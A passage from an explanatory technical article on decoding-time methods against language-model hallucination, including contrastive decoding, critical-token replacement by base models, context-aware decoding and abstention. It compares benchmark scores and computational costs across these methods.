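| Minus the hallucinating copy | 46.3 | 69.1 | 37.4 |
| Minus the 7B base model | 41.8 | 68.3 | 37.0 |
| Contrast between layers | 33.0 | 70.1 | 37.3 |
| Shifted activations | 37.0 | 48.8 | 22.7 |

Subtracting the hallucinating copy raised the TruthfulQA score by 8.7 points but lowered the TriviaQA score by 0.6, a drop small enough to be chance. For a tuned Mistral 7B model, Zhang and colleagues report that the method added about 20 points on TruthfulQA, while Jin and colleagues found that it changed the TriviaQA score by no more than 0.01 points. The 13B Llama model did gain about 1 point on TriviaQA and 2 on Natural Questions, so the method can help recall, but much less than the TruthfulQA scores suggest.

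Subtracting the ordinary base model exaggerates whatever chat tuning changed. It involves no training on falsehoods, yet it produced almost half of the TruthfulQA gain. Liu and colleagues also saw truthfulness rise when they increased the strength of proxy-tuning. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pushing the model further toward denying popular claims, which does little to help it choose between two names in a trivia answer.

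On biographies, the method raised the 7B chat model's FActScore from 63.8 to 66.3, with slightly more facts per response. That is higher than the 70B chat model's 64.4, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the 7B model wrote a biography for only 36% of the people, compared with 51% for the 70B model. Multiplying the response rate, the facts per response and the share of facts supported gives about 11 supported facts per request for the 7B model and 14 for the 70B model. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, going from 46.4% to 46.0%.

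Newer versions differ mainly in how they create the bad reference. *HICD* (2025) disperses the model's attention so that less of it falls on relevant words. *DHI* (2026) needs no false examples, because it trains the copy on true ones with a modified objective that makes it hallucinate. DeCoRe, described in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, switches off the attention heads that retrieve earlier text and adjusts the contrast according to the model's uncertainty. Huang notes that a weakened model may have lost ordinary language skills as well as accuracy, in which case subtracting it rewards fluency along with facts. All of these methods have to solve this problem.

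### Returning to the base model for names and numbers

Jin and colleagues believed that tuning had damaged the recall of chat models, so they instead let the base model choose the few words on which an answer's accuracy depends. These words, which they call critical tokens, include names, dates, numbers and short statements of fact.

To find critical words automatically, the researchers had the Llama 2 70B chat model write questions about Wikipedia articles, answer them, and mark the critical words in its answers. The answers didn't have to be correct, since a wrong date appears in the same place as a right one would. About 11% of the tokens were critical. The researchers then trained a 13B model to label each token as critical or not, and it was right 83% of the time.

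The method generates an answer as follows:

1. The chat model samples a candidate for the next token.
2. The classifier reads the question, the answer so far and the candidate, and decides whether the candidate is critical.
3. If it isn't, the candidate stays.
4. If it is, the base model replaces it with its own most probable token. The base model's prompt contains several sample questions and answers, followed by the new question and the answer so far.
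5. All three models receive the chosen token, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

Nothing is added or subtracted here. At a critical token, the chat model's odds between two names are discarded and the base model's odds take their place, so the method helps if the base model is more likely to prefer the right name. The TriviaQA scores are:

| Model | Chat, sampled | Chat, greedy | Combined | Base, greedy, five examples |
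|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.68 | 69.72 | 72.40 | 76.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.63 | 75.85 | 79.93 | 83.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.54 | 83.29 | 88.02 | 91.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.77 | 77.36 | 80.07 | 76.62 |

For the 70B model, the combination closed 59% of the gap between the chat model and the base model under greedy decoding. In one example, when asked which artist married Jane Asher in 1981, the 70B chat model answered Paul McCartney with both greedy decoding and sampling. The combined system correctly answered Gerald Scarfe.

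Mistral is an exception to the idea that tuning harms recall, since its chat model scored slightly higher than its base model. The combination of the two still scored higher than either. Jin and colleagues suggest that their sample questions, which they had designed with Llama 2, suited the Mistral base model badly, and that the chat model's partly written answer helped the base model use its stored knowledge. If so, the base model's score when used alone understated its recall.

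The scores come from a lenient test that counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere. A long answer has more chances to match, and one that mentions two dates is marked correct if either matches. When asked when *A Wrinkle in Time* came out in Canada, the combined system gave 1963 for the book and March 9, 2018 for the film. False statements elsewhere in an answer don't count against it. Such choices have a large effect. Liu and colleagues had measured 45.2% on TriviaQA for the same 70B base model, using exact matching and no sample questions, while Jin and colleagues measured 91.4%.

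The benefit is smaller for the longer biographies. The combined system had a FActScore of 63.9, compared with 58.0 for the 7B chat model with sampling and 63.8 for the same model with greedy decoding. Always taking the most probable token would therefore have given almost all of the improvement over sampling. However, the combined system keeps the variety of sampled text, because it fixes only the critical words.

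Jin and colleagues also combined models of different sizes. A 7B chat model scored 80.4% on TriviaQA when the 70B base model generated the critical tokens, and 72.4% when the 7B base model did. The chat model and the classifier were the same in both cases, so the 8-point gain must come from the larger base model. This supports the view that the scale of pretraining matters for recall.

A classifier that looks for names and numbers can miss the word that decides whether an answer is true. When the tuned Mistral model wrongly answered that Facebook had not changed its name, the error began at "No". A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that newer fine-tuning may leave a model at least as accurate as its base. Reinforcement learning has since improved the recall of tuned models, as Yang and colleagues found, and handing control back to the base could remove that improvement.

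### When no model has the fact

None of these methods can supply a fact that is missing from every model involved. If each model gives the right answer and a wrong one the same probability, all the log-odds are zero, and so is any weighted sum of them.

In practice the log-odds will be small random numbers, and a strong contrast can turn them into high confidence. Suppose that, by chance, the preferred model has log-odds of −0.2 for the right answer and the reference has 0.3. With $b=5$ in the formula above, the combined log-odds are $-0.2+5(-0.5)=-2.7$. Each model alone is close to even, but the combination gives the wrong answer about 94% of the probability. A developer who treats high confidence as a sign of knowledge would be misled.

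This limit applies to the combined information in all the models, so a combination can still do better than the best model in it. GPT-3.5 improved on recent news when combined with a weaker 7B model because the 7B model contained information that GPT-3.5 lacked.

If none of the models contains the fact, it has to come from outside. Huang cites a test in which adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points on questions about changing facts and questions with false premises. Under the test's strict grading, every claim in an answer had to be right. The questions suited retrieval because many of the answers had changed since GPT-4's training, and the gain would be smaller on facts that a model has already learned. Increasing the number of search results from one to five raised accuracy by 9.2 points, but increasing it from ten to fifteen raised accuracy by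 only 2.

Context-aware decoding can help a model use a retrieved passage. It computes the next token's probabilities with and without the passage and amplifies the difference. This makes the model follow the passage more closely, whether or not the passage is right. If a search for the head of an institution returns an old article, the method will probably boost the former head's name the most. Huang therefore recommends testing these methods on correct passages, misleading ones and ones that omit the answer.

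The remaining option is to abstain. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, another method in Huang's review, mixes the logits from three prompts, one that relies on the model's memory, one that includes a passage and one that tells the model to abstain:

$$w_m z_m+w_c z_c+(1-w_m-w_c)\,z_a$$

The weights $w_m$ and $w_c$ depend on how confident the model is with each source, so abstention has more influence when both are low. The method needs no retraining, but it relies on the model's confidence even when that confidence is misplaced. Like any form of abstention, it can also reduce errors without making the remaining answers more reliable.

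### Answers a model recognises but rarely gives

A model can know a fact to varying degrees. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studies hidden knowledge, meaning answers that a model can recognise as correct but hardly ever generates. The information is somewhere in the network, so the limit on reweighting doesn't strictly apply, but token-level methods have trouble reaching it.

Suppose the right name has a probability of 0.0001 and a wrong one has 0.5. To make them equally likely, a method has to multiply the odds of the right name relative to the wrong one by 5,000, a shift of 8.5 in log-odds. Contrastive decoding and similar methods would exclude the right name because it is so much less probable than the most likely token. Loosening that rule would let the name in, along with thousands of equally unlikely tokens that are wrong. As the "NetMessage" example showed, one of those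 can easily be chosen instead.

A developer could instead generate many complete answers and have the model pick the best. The model may recognise the correct answer, but only if it is among the samples. If each attempt has a 0.0001 probability of producing it, 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of including it. The judge also shares the generator's mistakes because they are the same model. Huang warns that a model may repeat a widely memorised misconception consistently and confidently, so agreement between its samples is much weaker evidence than a reliable source.

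Reasoning before answering may be more promising for such facts, because it changes the text the model continues from. If the model first generates related facts, the right name may become likely enough to appear in the answer, as Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found for many questions.

### Running several models at once

All of the methods that combine models need memory for each of them. The totals below are simple sums of the parameters:

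| Method | Models in memory | Total | Compared with the main model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, Pythia | 6.9B and 70M | 7.0B | 1.01 times |
| Hallucinating copy, Llama 2 7B | 7B and 7B | 14B | 2 times |
| Proxy-tuning, Llama 2 13B | 13B, 7B and 7B | 27B | 2.1 times |
| Proxy-tuning, Llama 2 70B | 70B, 7B and 7B | 84B | 1.2 times |
| Critical tokens, Llama 2 70B | 70B, 70B and 13B | 153B | 2.2 times |

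Proxy-tuning adds relatively less computation as the main model grows, and Liu and colleagues found that the relative slowdown shrinks too. Running the three networks one after another took about 2.4 times as long as running a directly tuned model at 13B and about 1.5 times as long at 70B. In a pilot test, running the networks at the same time nearly eliminated the delay but used three processors instead of one.

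Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding to make up-scaling nearly 2.5 times as fast, with the small chat model drafting eight tokens at a time. Drafts of 16 tokens gave a smaller speed-up, probably because more of each draft was discarded. The speed-up isn't an advantage over direct tuning, since a developer could also speed up the 70B chat model with drafts from the 7B one.

Proxy-tuning takes more computation to run, but it saves training time. On the same four processors, Liu and colleagues needed 30 hours to tune a 7B model for TriviaQA and 459 hours to tune the 70B model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional parameters. At 70B, proxy-tuning saved more than nine tenths of the training time but scored about 13 points lower on recall. At 13B it saved little time, because LoRA took only 34 hours. LoRA also scored 66.0%, 10 points more than proxy-tuning, and produced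 a single model that could answer without running the other two. Proxy-tuning did better on arithmetic at that size, scoring 43.9% compared with 32.4%, perhaps because the long, unusual format of the solutions was harder to learn with LoRA.
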